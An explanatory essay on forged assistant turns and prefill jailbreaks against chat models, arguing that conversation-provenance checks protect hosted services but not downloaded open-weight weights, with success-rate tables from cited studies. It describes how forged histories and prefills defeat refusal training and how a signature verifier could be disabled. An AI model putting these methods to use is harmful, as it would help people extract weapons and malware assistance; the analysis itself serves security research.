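# Why checking who wrote a conversation cannot protect open-weight language models

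## How a chat model reads a conversation, and who writes it

An open-weight language model, such as Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS, is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Other models, such as Claude, stay on their developer's servers, and people use them through an app or a programming interface (API). Developers of both kinds train their chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a chemical weapon. People have found many ways, called jailbreaks, to get around this training. In one family of jailbreaks, the attacker falsifies the conversation around the harmful request by adding text in the assistant's role that the model never produced.

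A company that hosts a model can check that each assistant turn came from its model, for example by keeping its own record of the conversation. But someone who runs downloaded weights writes the whole conversation and can remove any such check. To understand why, and what protection might be left, we need to know how a conversation gets into a model.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The serving code (the software around the weights) picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit. Developers first train a "base" model on a huge body of text, which it learns to continue, and then train it further on conversations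 to make a chat model. *Chat templates*, Hugging Face's guide to its software for running models, emphasizes that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens.

The serving code starts from a list of messages, each with a role: system for standing instructions, user for the person, assistant for the model. The chat template is the fixed format that turns this list into a single sequence. Take a conversation of three messages. The user asks for the capital of Peru (call this message m1), the assistant answers that it is Lima (m2), and the user asks how many people live there (m3). Let U stand for the role token that opens a user's turn, A for the role token that opens an assistant's turn, E for the token that closes a turn, and ⊕ for joining end to end. The model then receives

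x = U ⊕ m1 ⊕ E ⊕ A ⊕ m2 ⊕ E ⊕ U ⊕ m3 ⊕ E ⊕ A

The notation is a simplified version of the one in *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which studies the weaknesses that templates create. The last A, which has no message after it, marks where the assistant's reply begins. Without it, some models continue the user's message instead of answering. Templates differ between models, even between two chat models trained from the same base model, and a model performs much worse with the wrong template.

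Jiang and colleagues observe, however, that the model must follow the template's format but the user doesn't have to. Anyone who can write the token sequence directly can also write the role tokens.

### No input for authorship

Write y_1, y_2 and so on for the tokens of the reply. At step t the model supplies

P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

that is, the probability of the next token given the conversation so far and the part of the reply that already exists. The formula is standard; Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, take it as their starting point. Everything the model conditions on stands to the right of the bar, and all of it is tokens in a certain order. No term records where a token came from.

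Suppose the model generated "Lima" and the serving code copied the word into m2. If a person had typed "Lima" into m2 instead, the sequence x would be the same, and so would the probabilities for the reply. If the person had typed "Arequipa", x would be different, but it would still contain no sign that a person typed it. The role token in front of m2 is a label, and whoever assembles the sequence writes the label along with the text.

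A model can sometimes infer from the text itself that the words are not its own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that the entropy of a chat model's next-token predictions, which measures how widely it spreads its probabilities, is three to four times lower on the model's own text than on other text. The effect grows with model size and is essentially absent in the smallest models tested. Asking a model outright gives weaker results. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 told forged assistant text from its own with a balanced accuracy of 55 to 68%, where guessing gives 50%. Under the most favorable prompting, however, it caught 95% of forged reasoning passages.

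Such inferences rest largely on style. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify a role from a model's internal activations. They used identical web text under different role tokens, so the classifiers could learn only how the tokens affected the activations. They then ran the classifiers on a conversation about gardening that included passages of the model's own reasoning. On average, the classifiers put the probability that these passages were reasoning at 85% with the correct role tokens, 83% with no role tokens, and 85% when the researchers labeled the entire conversation as user text. The detailed case study covers one conversation and one model, gpt-oss-20b, but Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others.

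A model may have some evidence about who wrote a turn, but that evidence is the writing style, which a forger can choose. It is therefore much weaker than a record of authorship.

### Where the forged text goes

A forged turn is text in the assistant's role that the model did not write. The simplest forgery changes one earlier turn. In the example above, the attacker would replace m2 and then write a user message that builds on the replacement. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* introduced the Context Compliance Attack, which needs only one forged turn.

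An attacker can also invent a long run of exchanges in which the assistant appears to comply with harmful requests. Language models continue patterns, so a long series of compliant answers makes another more likely. Ye and colleagues list this kind of false assistant history among known jailbreak methods and credit it to 2024 work by Anil and colleagues.

A prefill is a forged opening of the reply that the model is about to generate. The attacker adds tokens of their own after the final A in the sequence. If there are k of these, ŷ_1 to ŷ_k, the first token the model itself contributes comes from

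P(y_{k+1} | x, ŷ_1, …, ŷ_k)

After a forged history, however long, the model still writes its reply from the first token and can open with a refusal. A prefill supplies the start of the reply, so the model can refuse only partway through. An operator can also prefill the reasoning of a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

Prefilling has ordinary uses, so tools for it are easy to find. Hugging Face recommends it for making a model start its answer in a fixed data format. The company's software has a setting that removes the closing token from the last message so that the model continues that message. One of its standard tools turns this setting on automatically when the last message has the assistant role.

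### Who assembles the sequence

Many hosted services leave it to their customers to keep the conversation history. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* says the service is stateless by default, meaning it keeps nothing between requests, so the client (the customer's program) sends the full conversation each time. The guide also says that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude and that developers can write them. OpenAI likewise tells developers that each text-generation request is independent and stateless, but offers two ways to have its servers keep the conversation. Anthropic has a comparable option in beta.

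Microsoft attributes the stateless design to scalability, because servers need no storage for conversations and any server can handle the next request. Stateful services, including the consumer products ChatGPT and Copilot, keep the history on the provider's side, and their users contribute only user messages.

A provider can also treat the forms of forgery differently. For models after the Claude 4.5 generation, Anthropic's API rejects any request that ends in a prefill but still accepts earlier assistant turns that the client wrote.

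No provider is involved when someone runs downloaded weights. The table shows who controls what. The attacker is the client in the middle column and can be the operator (whoever runs the model and its serving code) in the last column.

| | App that stores the conversation | Stateless API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier assistant turns | Provider | Client | Operator |
| Opening of the reply | Provider | Client, if the provider allows prefills | Operator |
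| Chat template and role tokens | Provider | Usually the provider | Operator |
| Sampling settings, number of tries | Provider | Client, within the provider's limits | Operator |
| Filters on input and output | Provider | Provider | Operator |

Companies that keep their weights private often run separate filters that screen requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. Struppek and colleagues note that an operator running a model on a local machine can disable such filters, so an open-weight model's protection depends mainly on its training.

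A company that hosts an open-weight model on its own servers is the operator, and it can store conversations and filter answers. These measures protect the company's service but do not affect copies of the same weights on other people's computers.

### Refusal training

The safeguard inside the weights is refusal training, which works by changing the model's next-token probabilities. Jiang and colleagues list the standard methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies, including refusals of harmful requests. In preference tuning, people or other models compare candidate replies, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. Developers also use red-teaming, in which testers look for harmful requests that the model still answers. The training conversations follow the chat template, and the model is generally trained to predict only the assistant's side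 of them. According to Struppek and colleagues, the model often learns to put high probability on the opening words of a refusal directly after a harmful request. A compliant prefill starts the reply past that point, which makes words of refusal less likely. The tendency to refuse is strong in conversations like those in training and of uncertain strength elsewhere. A model that refuses to answer may well have learned the answer.

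### What an attack success rate counts

Researchers measure an attack's strength by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate counts goals reached rather than attacks that worked, so the name is a little misleading. If an attacker tries a request fifty times and succeeds once, the request counts as a success. A rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how many tries the attacker had and who or what judged the answers.

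The effect of the number of tries is easy to compute in a simple case. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per try (p = 1%). Over 90 tries, the chance of at least one success rises to about 60%, though the attack itself is no better. Real requests differ in difficulty, so this is only an illustration, but the same thing happens in published comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues examine one in which a new method scored 89% against a rival's 31% on the same model. The new method had 392 responses per request to choose from, while the rival had only one.

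They also tried using no attack at all. They sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open-weight model from Meta, fifty times each at a high randomness setting, and for 83% of the requests at least one answer counted as a success. The best of seventeen jailbreak methods in an earlier evaluation had reached 88%, under a different judge. (Some of the 160 requests were hardly harmful, as Chouldechova and colleagues themselves complain.)

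The judge matters at least as much. A crude judge searches the answer for stock phrases of refusal and counts a success if it finds none. Other judges are trained classifiers, or language models that score the answer against written criteria. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, unaltered, 100 times each. The success rate was 100% by phrase matching, 80% by a trained classifier and 50% by a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%. Much of the gap seems to come from incoherent output, which contains neither a refusal nor any help. The study is small, with three models and no repeat runs, but noise is unlikely to explain such a wide spread. There is also no agreed standard. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six commonly used judges and notes that they use different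 definitions of success.

Even a fairly accurate judge can mislead. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues show that with one try per request the measured rate will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In one example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge reports 60% for one system and 46% for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two.

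Struppek and colleagues ran a large study of prefills and found success rates near 100% for most recent open-weight models. They are unusually explicit about how many tries they allow and what counts as a success. They test 23 prefill strategies in five variants each, or 115 tries per request, and give a baseline without prefills the same number of tries. They report the share of requests for which at least one strategy worked, and separately the rate for the single best strategy with its five variants. In their main results, an answer counts as a success only if two different judges both rate it as strongly helpful to the harmful request.

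For downloaded weights, the figure for many tries is the relevant one, because the operator can run the model as often as the hardware allows and no provider can notice the failed attempts or close the account.

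## The case for authenticating the conversation, and why it ends at the download

A company that hosts a model can notice failed attempts, and it can also refuse to run the model on a conversation the model never had. A provenance defense checks that the model wrote the assistant turns in a conversation. The company might keep its own copy of the conversation, sign the history so that it can detect changes, or forbid customers from writing in the assistant's role.

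The case for such checks begins with how chat models are trained. According to *Trojan Horse Prompting* (2025), a paper on forged assistant messages, safety training teaches models to scrutinize what users write but usually not their own earlier statements. Training conversations are designed to contain good assistant turns, so a model learns to trust anything labeled as the assistant's. The paper compares this to software that checks a password at login and then accepts every later request. If that diagnosis is right, the obvious fix is to add the missing check. Ordinary software can compare two records exactly, while a model can only guess at authorship from style.

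### One forged turn, eleven tasks

Mark Russinovich and Ahmed Salem of Microsoft made this case in March 2025 in their study of the Context Compliance Attack. They chose 11 tasks, including a recipe for ricin, a ransomware program, a white nationalist manifesto and a rant full of swearing. For each task they inserted one forged assistant turn, which made the request look like the next step in an ongoing discussion. They tried each task up to five times per model and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked. They checked every output by hand, which avoids the problems with automatic judges.

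The attack worked on nearly every model. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Yi 1.5 34B (B stands for bill ​ion parameters) completed all 11 tasks, as did Google's Gemini 2 Flash. Of OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 completed nine tasks, o3-mini eight and o1 six. The tasks o1 did not complete included those on methamphetamine, ricin, ransomware and pipe bombs. Most successes came on the first try. Russinovich and Salem also noticed that a model that had complied on one topic could become more likely to help with related ones.

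The study gives no results for the same requests without the forged turn, so we can't tell how much the forgery added. It may have added very little for the mildest tasks, such as the rant about inflation, but that is much less plausible for ricin or ransomware, which developers train their models to refuse.

Llama 2 completed none of the tasks, at either 7B or 70B, and Russinovich and Salem do not explain why. The reason can't be that Llama 2 is hard to break in general, since Chouldechova and colleagues broke the 7B version just by repeating plain requests. Llama 2's result suggests that something in models' weights can make them respond very differently to the same kind of forgery.

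### Storing or signing the history

Russinovich and Salem propose two remedies for hosted models. The simpler one is to keep the conversation history on the server, as ChatGPT and Copilot already do. An attacker then cannot forge the assistant's turns, so the attack does not work on either service, according to Microsoft. Their main concern is the cost of storing every customer's chats, which a provider can reduce by storing them briefly. In Anthropic's beta version, a conversation expires five minutes after the last request, and the company deletes it within an hour of its last use.

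The other remedy is a signed history, which the customer can store. Microsoft does not give a design, but a simple one would work as follows. Let H_n be the whole conversation up to and including the assistant's nth reply. After generating that reply, the provider uses a secret key sk to compute

s_n = Sign(sk, H_n)

and returns s_n along with the reply. The customer sends both H_n and s_n with the next request. The provider checks that the signature matches the history before it runs the model. If the customer has changed even one character of H_n, the check fails. The customer can't make a new signature to fit the altered text, because producing a valid one without the secret key is computationally infeasible, as *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) explains in its account of digital signatures. Signing the whole history, and not each reply separately, also stops a forger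 from moving a genuine reply into a different conversation.

Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, tested a check of this general type. Their software computes a digest (a short fingerprint of the text) after each turn and recomputes it before the next. It caught all 126 alterations on each model they tested, with no false alarms. This is unsurprising, since changing the text changes the digest whichever model is running, but that reliability is the method's appeal. In the same experiments, several older defenses that look for suspicious patterns in the text flagged 35% to 50% of harmless sessions. Checks on stored history also add little running time, only 2 to 4% of the total in a system that Giovanny and colleagues cite.

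*When AI Meets the Web* (2025) examined 17 plugins that website owners use to add a chatbot to their pages. In eight of them, used on about 8,000 websites, the visitor's browser sent the full conversation history with each message and the plugin never verified it, so a visitor could forge assistant turns. Seven of the eight also let visitors forge system messages, which models treat as standing instructions. None of the eight showed the website's owner any sign of the forgery. Giovanny and colleagues report from the same research that forged histories made injected instructions three to eight times as likely to succeed.

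After the researchers reported the problem, the maker of the most widely used plugin fixed it. The maker is clearly the one who should run the check here, because the attacker is a visitor and the maker can verify the history on a machine the visitor doesn't control.

Even there, authentication solves only part of the problem. Giovanny and colleagues stress that a valid record proves only that the system stored a text, which may still be false or harmful. If a user gets a harmful answer through some other jailbreak, the provider will sign that answer, and the user can build on it. The user also always writes the newest message, and Giovanny and colleagues argue informally that no check outside the model can catch malicious instructions there without also flagging some legitimate ones. An attacker could put a made-up transcript in that message. This may work to some degree, because models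 seem to infer roles largely from style, as Ye and colleagues found.

### What providers check now

Providers apply these remedies unevenly. In *Sockpuppeting* (2026), Kien Do of the security company Trend Micro tested prefills with 420 attempts per model to obtain malicious code or the hidden system prompt. The article mentions 11 models but lists results for ten. Seven accepted prefills, with success rates from 0.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 15.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the other three, the API rejected the request before it reached the model, so no attempts succeeded.

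Trend Micro's rates look low beside those of Struppek and colleagues, but they measure the share of single attempts that worked, while Struppek and colleagues count a request as broken if at least one of many attempts worked. The two studies also used different requests.

One of the three blocked models was Llama 3.1 8B, which Trend Micro reached through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, who devised the method, had a 77% success rate on this model, according to Do, and it completed all 11 of Microsoft's tasks. Bedrock's rule kept the forged text from reaching the model, and nothing suggests that Bedrock's copy was any harder to fool. Similarly, Trend Micro lists OpenAI's own API as blocking prefills, but it tested GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service, which accepted them. An OpenAI engineer quoted in the article said the company blocks prefills because they are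 so effective that they get around some of its safety training.

The providers' documentation confirms much of this. Anthropic still bans prefills, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. But AWS's *Anthropic Claude Messages API* describes prefilling as a technique for Claude models on Bedrock, so the block that Trend Micro encountered there probably depends on the model.

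Anthropic also uses something close to Microsoft's signed history. Its API gives customers Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which they send back with later requests. Each block carries a signature that, according to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, is used to verify that Claude generated the reasoning. The API now also checks that the system prompt, the tools and all earlier messages match those Claude had when it generated the block. If they don't, the customer gets an error or can choose to have the block dropped. This rule applies to all accounts using Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2, but for four slightly older models it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026.

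Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* presents the rule mainly as protection against distillation rather than jailbreaks. Distillation here means training another model on Claude's output without permission. A customer could edit the text before a reasoning block to get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. Anthropic's page for developers, *preserved thinking*, gives a purpose closer to Microsoft's, describing the rule as a way to prevent anyone from taking reasoning produced under one set of instructions and replaying it under another, possibly adversarial set.

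The check has a large gap as a defense against forged turns, because it applies only when the history contains a reasoning block. A customer can remove all the blocks, which Anthropic suggests as one fix for failed requests, and the API will still accept the remaining text. A wholly invented history has no blocks to check.

Google's *Thought signatures* describes a narrower check. Gemini 3 models attach signatures to function calls, which are requests to use an outside tool. The API rejects a request if a required signature is missing from the current turn, but it does not enforce signatures on earlier turns or ordinary text. Google also documents a placeholder that skips validation, for customers who need to include function calls that its model did not make.

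These gaps are partly deliberate, because customers have legitimate reasons to edit histories. They summarize old turns to save space, insert reminders, or move a conversation from one company's model to another's. Anthropic expects that when customers' software needs changes under the new rule, the most common reason will be that it does its own summarizing. A provider that signed and checked everything would have to offer substitutes for all of these edits, as Anthropic has begun to do. That is a real burden, but a provider that worries enough about forged turns can take it on.

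### Who runs the check

An open-weight developer can't buy the same protection at any price. Microsoft notes that its two remedies mainly suit models behind an API and that open models are especially exposed. It leaves out the steps in between, but they are short:

1. A provenance defense compares the conversation with a record or a signature and stops the model from running if the two don't match.
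2. This protects against an attacker only if someone other than the attacker makes the comparison and enforces the result.
3. Whoever runs downloaded weights assembles the conversation, starts the model and decides whether any comparison takes place.
4. The person who runs downloaded weights can be the attacker.
5. Therefore, a provenance defense outside the weights does not protect against that attacker.

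The second premise is a little too strong as stated, because a check can discourage people even if they are able to remove it. If every popular program for running models rejected forged turns, some attackers would presumably give up. But the popular programs don't do this. Do reports that Ollama, vLLM and TGI, which people use to run models on their own machines, place no restrictions on the order of messages by default, so they accept prefills. Changing the default would inconvenience the many people who use prefills to control the format of an answer, and it would take only one person to publish a version without the check. The check would therefore do very little to stop someone who is looking for help with a weapon.

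*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to decide which safeguards deserve study specifically for open-weight models. A safeguard qualifies only if it applies to open releases and users can't trivially disable it. Filters for harmful outputs, provenance defenses, and separate programs that monitor the model's internal signals all fail this test because the operator runs them.

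The criterion does not imply that such tools are useless. Casper and colleagues think filters can be very valuable to release alongside an open-weight model. A business that runs a customer-service bot on downloaded weights, for example, doesn't want its customers to forge histories, so it will leave the check on. The criterion also doesn't cover safeguards that take some effort to remove. It is harder to say how much effort would be enough, and that question arises for every safeguard that developers try to build into the weights.

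The same limit appears in research on authentication. The guarantee that Giovanny and colleagues prove assumes that the attacker has neither the model's weights nor the keys for the checks, and that the software storing the conversation is not malicious. They say that no check of their kind can help if that software is malicious. An operator has the weights, can read any keys on the machine and can rewrite the software.

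### A signature check inside the model

One proposal might escape the argument, because the conclusion covers only defenses outside the weights and Microsoft suggests moving the check inside them. The model's architecture would read signatures together with the text and reject any history with an invalid signature. Microsoft describes this idea in only a few sentences, with no design or test, so the objections below are reasoning about what a design would need, not results from trying to build one.

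A neural network can verify a signature. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) describes one that does so with only four layers. Its input is a message of k bits followed by a signature of ℓ bits. The network verifies the signature by testing whether several linear equations all hold. Each variable in these equations is the product of one message bit and one signature bit, and the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a fixed power of two. Unlike Microsoft's work, the paper concerns how someone who trains a model could hide a backdoor that opens only for the holder of a secret key, but the same kind of circuit could in principle check a conversation.

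On a hosted service, the provider generates each reply and signs it. When a model runs offline, the provider isn't there to sign new turns. Systems for authenticating conversations normally assume two parties with different interests. *VCT* (2026), a design for verifiable records of conversations, considers a user who invents context to blame the server and a server that alters what the user wrote. That assumption fails with downloaded weights, because one person is both the user and the server.

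The operator could send every reply to the developer for a signature, but the model would then need a connection to the developer, which removes much of the point of downloading it. The developer would also have to check that the model wrote each reply. Running the model again would not confirm this, because sampling is random and may produce a different reply. Under plain sampling, every sequence of tokens has a probability above zero, so the model could have produced any forged reply. At best, the developer could refuse to sign replies that looked very unlikely.

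If the signing key instead ships with the model, the attacker has it, and a signature is secure only if the attacker doesn't have the key. Hiding the key among the weights doesn't help much, because the attacker can run the part of the network that signs without extracting the key. That part receives tokens like the rest of the model, and the tokens don't record who wrote them.

Even a more careful design that signs only text the model has just generated would not stop an operator from forging a turn. The serving code picks each token, so the operator can have it pick the forged turn's tokens one at a time and ignore the model's probabilities. The model then performs the same computation as if it had generated that text itself.

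Prefills are even harder to cover, because an unfinished reply has no signature. *VCT*, for example, records a question and its answer only once the server has returned the answer. If the verifier ignores the partial reply, prefills go unchecked. If it requires a signature for the partial reply, something must sign again after every token, and the signer has no better way to determine where each token came from. A hosted provider avoids this problem by refusing all prefills, but no one can force an operator to do the same.

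Finally, what stops the operator from removing the verifier? In the construction that *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* describes, the verification circuit runs in parallel with the original model. A valid signature switches the output from the original model to the backdoor. A safeguard would use the switch the other way round. Let f(x) be the model's normal output on input x, let r be a refusal, and let V(x) be 1 if the signature is valid and 0 if it isn't. The protected model's output is

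V(x) · f(x) + (1 − V(x)) · r

An operator who fixes V(x) at 1 gets f(x) every time without a valid signature, even though signatures are still hard to forge.

Hiding the verifier from the operator might help. Goldwasser and colleagues designed their small network to look like a naturally trained one, although they could not prove that this version is undetectable. But a public safeguard lacks the secrecy that benefits a backdoor, because if a developer announces that a model checks signatures, people will look for the circuit that does it. Weight editing might also disable the circuit even if nobody had located it.

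A developer could try to make the rest of the model depend on the signature, for example by encrypting the weights and having a valid signature supply the key. The operator would then receive the key with the first valid conversation and could keep the decrypted weights.

The developer could prevent this by allowing the weights to run only inside secure hardware that hides them from the machine's owner. The hardware would check the conversation on the developer's behalf, so the check would again be outside the owner's control. Even if the hardware could withstand a determined owner, the developer would have given up the openness that the check was supposed to accommodate, because the owner could not inspect or alter the weights. The model would in effect be a hosted model running on a server in the customer's building.

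### Four attackers

The argument from control shows only that provenance defenses fail against the operator, the party running the model. Many people who use open-weight models pay a company to run them instead of downloading them. The table shows which checks still work against each of four kinds of attacker.

| Attacker | Stored or signed history | Ban on prefills | Input and output filters |
|---|---|---|---|
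| User of a chat window | Binding if the provider stores the conversation | Binding, since the user writes only user messages | Binding if the provider runs them |
| Client of a closed model's API | Binding if the provider requires it; Anthropic's and Google's signatures cover only part of the history | Binding for some providers and models | Binding if the provider runs them |
| Customer of a company that hosts open weights | Binding if the host requires it | Binding if the host imposes one, as Bedrock did for Llama 3.1 8B | Binding if the host runs them |
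| Operator of downloaded weights | Not binding | Not binding | Not binding |

A hosting company's customer is in much the same position as a client of a closed model's API, because the public weights don't change what the customer can send through the host's API. Checks at hosting companies may therefore prevent a good deal of misuse, particularly of the largest models, which need expensive hardware. They might matter most when the customer lacks the money or skill to run such a model independently.

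An attacker whom Bedrock blocks can download Llama 3.1 8B and run it without the check, or find a host with looser rules. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so an attacker it blocks can't download Claude to avoid the check.

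## What forged turns do to released open-weight models

Someone who runs downloaded weights faces only the safeguards built into them. Struppek and colleagues tested those safeguards against prefills in 50 open-weight models available in early 2026. Their main test set, ClearHarm, contains 179 unambiguously harmful requests, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another language model wrote most of the prefills, so the attacks took little manual work. The judges saw the request and the tested model's continuation but not the prefill, so they could not count an answer as harmful because of text in the prefill.

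The table shows the share of requests for which each approach got an answer that both judges rated strongly helpful. The five-try columns show the best of the 23 prefill strategies, or the best of 23 groups of five plain requests. The other columns count a request if any of the 115 tries succeeded.

| Model | Plain request, 5 tries | Plain request, 115 tries | Best prefill strategy, 5 tries | Any prefill strategy, 115 tries |
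|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 54% | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44% | 81% | 88% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23% | 67% | 91% | 97% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 16% | 74% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 8% | 9% | 92% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 6% | 7% | 87% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 1% | 1% | 32% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, prefill in the reasoning | 1% | 1% | 17% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, reasoning left empty | 15% | 30% | 91% | 100% |

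Kimi-K2-Thinking shows the effect most clearly. It gave a harmful answer to 9% of the plain requests in 115 tries, and to all of them with prefills. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick had such weak defenses that an attacker could get most of the harmful answers without prefills, by asking repeatedly.

Results were similar on a second set of 313 requests that also covers disinformation, hate, fraud and other crimes. The rates for any strategy on this set ranged from 80% to 97% across the eight models in the table, with GPT-OSS's reasoning left empty.

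Larger models were no safer against prefills. Among the Llama 3 chat models, the success rate for any strategy was 97% at both 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Rates this close to 100% could hardly reveal a difference, but the rates for the best single strategy were also similar, at 93% for Llama 3.1 8B, 93% for the 70B version and 91% for the 405B version. Size did seem to help against plain requests, where the rate over 115 tries fell from 93% for the 8B model to 81% for the 70B and 67% for the 405B, but this advantage disappeared with prefills. In one family, the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models, the larger versions were more vulnerable, with rates of 70%, 78% and 84% in order of size.

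The choice of prefill mattered much more. A generic promise to help worked for about 20% of requests on average across six large models, while the best strategy worked for 74%. The ranking of strategies also differed between models. A developer who tests a model with one crude prefill could therefore wrongly conclude that it is fairly safe.

### The two models that partly resisted

Qwen3-Next Thinking and GPT-OSS resisted the attack much better than the other models when the prefill was placed in their reasoning. According to Struppek and colleagues, GPT-OSS usually responded to forged reasoning by briefly explaining why the request was not allowed and then refusing. It recovered even though someone else had written the start of its reasoning, which is what a safeguard in the weights should enable a model to do.

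But an operator can leave GPT-OSS's reasoning stage empty and prefill the final answer instead, which raises the rate from 25% to 100%. Even without a prefill, skipping the reasoning raised the rate over 115 plain requests from 1% to 30%. DeepSeek-R1's rate instead fell, from 83% with reasoning to 14% without. This may be partly because a harmful passage in the reasoning counts as a success even if the model refuses in its final answer, as DeepSeek-R1 and several other models often did under prefill attack. Counting these passages makes sense for downloaded weights, because the operator can read everything the model generates, but it would overstate the danger on a hosted service that hides the reasoning.

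Skipping the reasoning can make the model's answers less accurate. GPT-OSS 120B normally solves 96% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark, but its score fell by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the strategy, when its reasoning was left empty and the answer was prefilled. Struppek and colleagues therefore tried a prefill tailored to the way GPT-OSS usually reasons. It succeeded on 92% of the harmful requests, compared with 17% for the best generic strategy in the reasoning stage, and lowered the mathematics score by only about 5 points. They say it needed no extensive tuning. A tailored prefill for Qwen3-Next Thinking raised the success rate for a single strategy from 32% to 55%, and to 84% when they also cut the reasoning short.

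Much of the apparent resistance was therefore resistance to prefills that didn't suit the model. Some of it also depends on the cautious rule that both judges must find the same answer harmful, which makes two models look considerably more robust than either judge alone would. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, one judge found a harmful answer to 96% of the requests and the other to 100%, but they agreed on the same answer for only 75%. For GPT-OSS 120B with forged reasoning, the judges found harmful answers to 40% and 84% of the requests, but agreed on the same answer for only 25%.

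All the judging was automatic, but a manual inspection found only a few errors, which did not seem to affect the overall trends. Most of the requests ask for general information and need little reasoning, so the study doesn't show how well prefills work for difficult technical questions. The rates measure how often a model can be made to give detailed help, but nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. Struppek and colleagues expect that most were, because the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions. This is plausible when an answer depends on recalling facts, but the drop in GPT-OSS's mathematics scores is a reason to doubt it when the answer requires reasoning and the attacker has skipped the model's reasoning stage.

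### How much comes from repetition

With 115 tries per request, a skeptic might suspect that persistence explains the results. If tries were independent, an attack with a 20% chance of success per try would reach, over five tries,

1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 = 1 − 0.328 ≈ 67%

Over 115 tries, it would be practically certain to succeed.

Real tries are not independent, however, because some requests are much harder than others for a given model. Suppose the average success rate is still 20%, but only because the model always answers a fifth of the requests and never answers the others. Five tries then give 20%, the same as one. Most real cases should lie between 20% and 67%. In general, if request i succeeds with probability p_i on each try, and tries on the same request are independent, the expected rate over K tries is the average of

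1 − (1 − p_i)^K

over all requests. This average can never be higher than the figure we would get by putting the average p into the formula, and the more the requests differ, the further it falls below. Prefills of the same kind also resemble each other, so if one variant fails on a request, the next is more likely to fail too.

GLM-4.7's results without prefills show how far from independent the tries can be. Its best group of five tries succeeded on 15.6% of the requests, or 28 of 179. If every request had the same chance and the tries were independent, 23 such groups would reach

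1 − (1 − 0.156)^23 ≈ 98%

The actual figure was 16.2%, or 29 requests. The other 110 tries added one request. Basing the calculation on the best group inflates the estimate somewhat, but even if a typical group had reached only 5%, independence would imply about 69%. Rates for other models rose more gradually. Llama 3.1 405B went from 23% to 67%, so repeated tries do help against some models.

The baseline with equally many tries separates the effect of prefills from that of repetition. Repetition alone gets Kimi-K2-Thinking to 9%, so the other 91 points must come from the prefills. For Llama 3.1 8B, 115 plain requests reach 93%, and prefills add only 5 points. Prefills mainly make the attack on that model faster, since the best prefill strategy reaches 93% in five tries.

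Repeated tries also give the judges more chances to make a mistake. If they wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, about 69% of requests would look broken after 115 tries even if the model never helped. The baseline makes this unlikely as a general explanation, because Qwen3-Next Thinking produced more than 20,000 answers to plain requests and the two judges together counted a success on only one of the 179 requests. The judges could make more mistakes on prefilled answers, which are a different kind of text, but it would be surprising if they made enough extra mistakes to explain the table.

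### What a prefill changes inside the model

A short prefill can eliminate most refusals. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) measured how refusal changes as the prefill gets longer. A harmful prefill of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence, cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in the open-weight models tested, including GPT-OSS. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic's API then allowed customers to prefill, resisted slightly longer prefills but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. With a 500-token prefill, Google's Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of requests in each of four test sets.

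They detected refusals by searching the next 50 tokens for stock phrases, which could miss refusals worded differently. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) used a trained classifier to judge the continuations and found similar results. It tested Llama 3.1 8B and two newer small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5-4B, which resisted prefills no better than Llama did. Prefills of 500 tokens succeeded on 83% to 94% of requests, and a single prefill used for every request succeeded on 54% to 89%.

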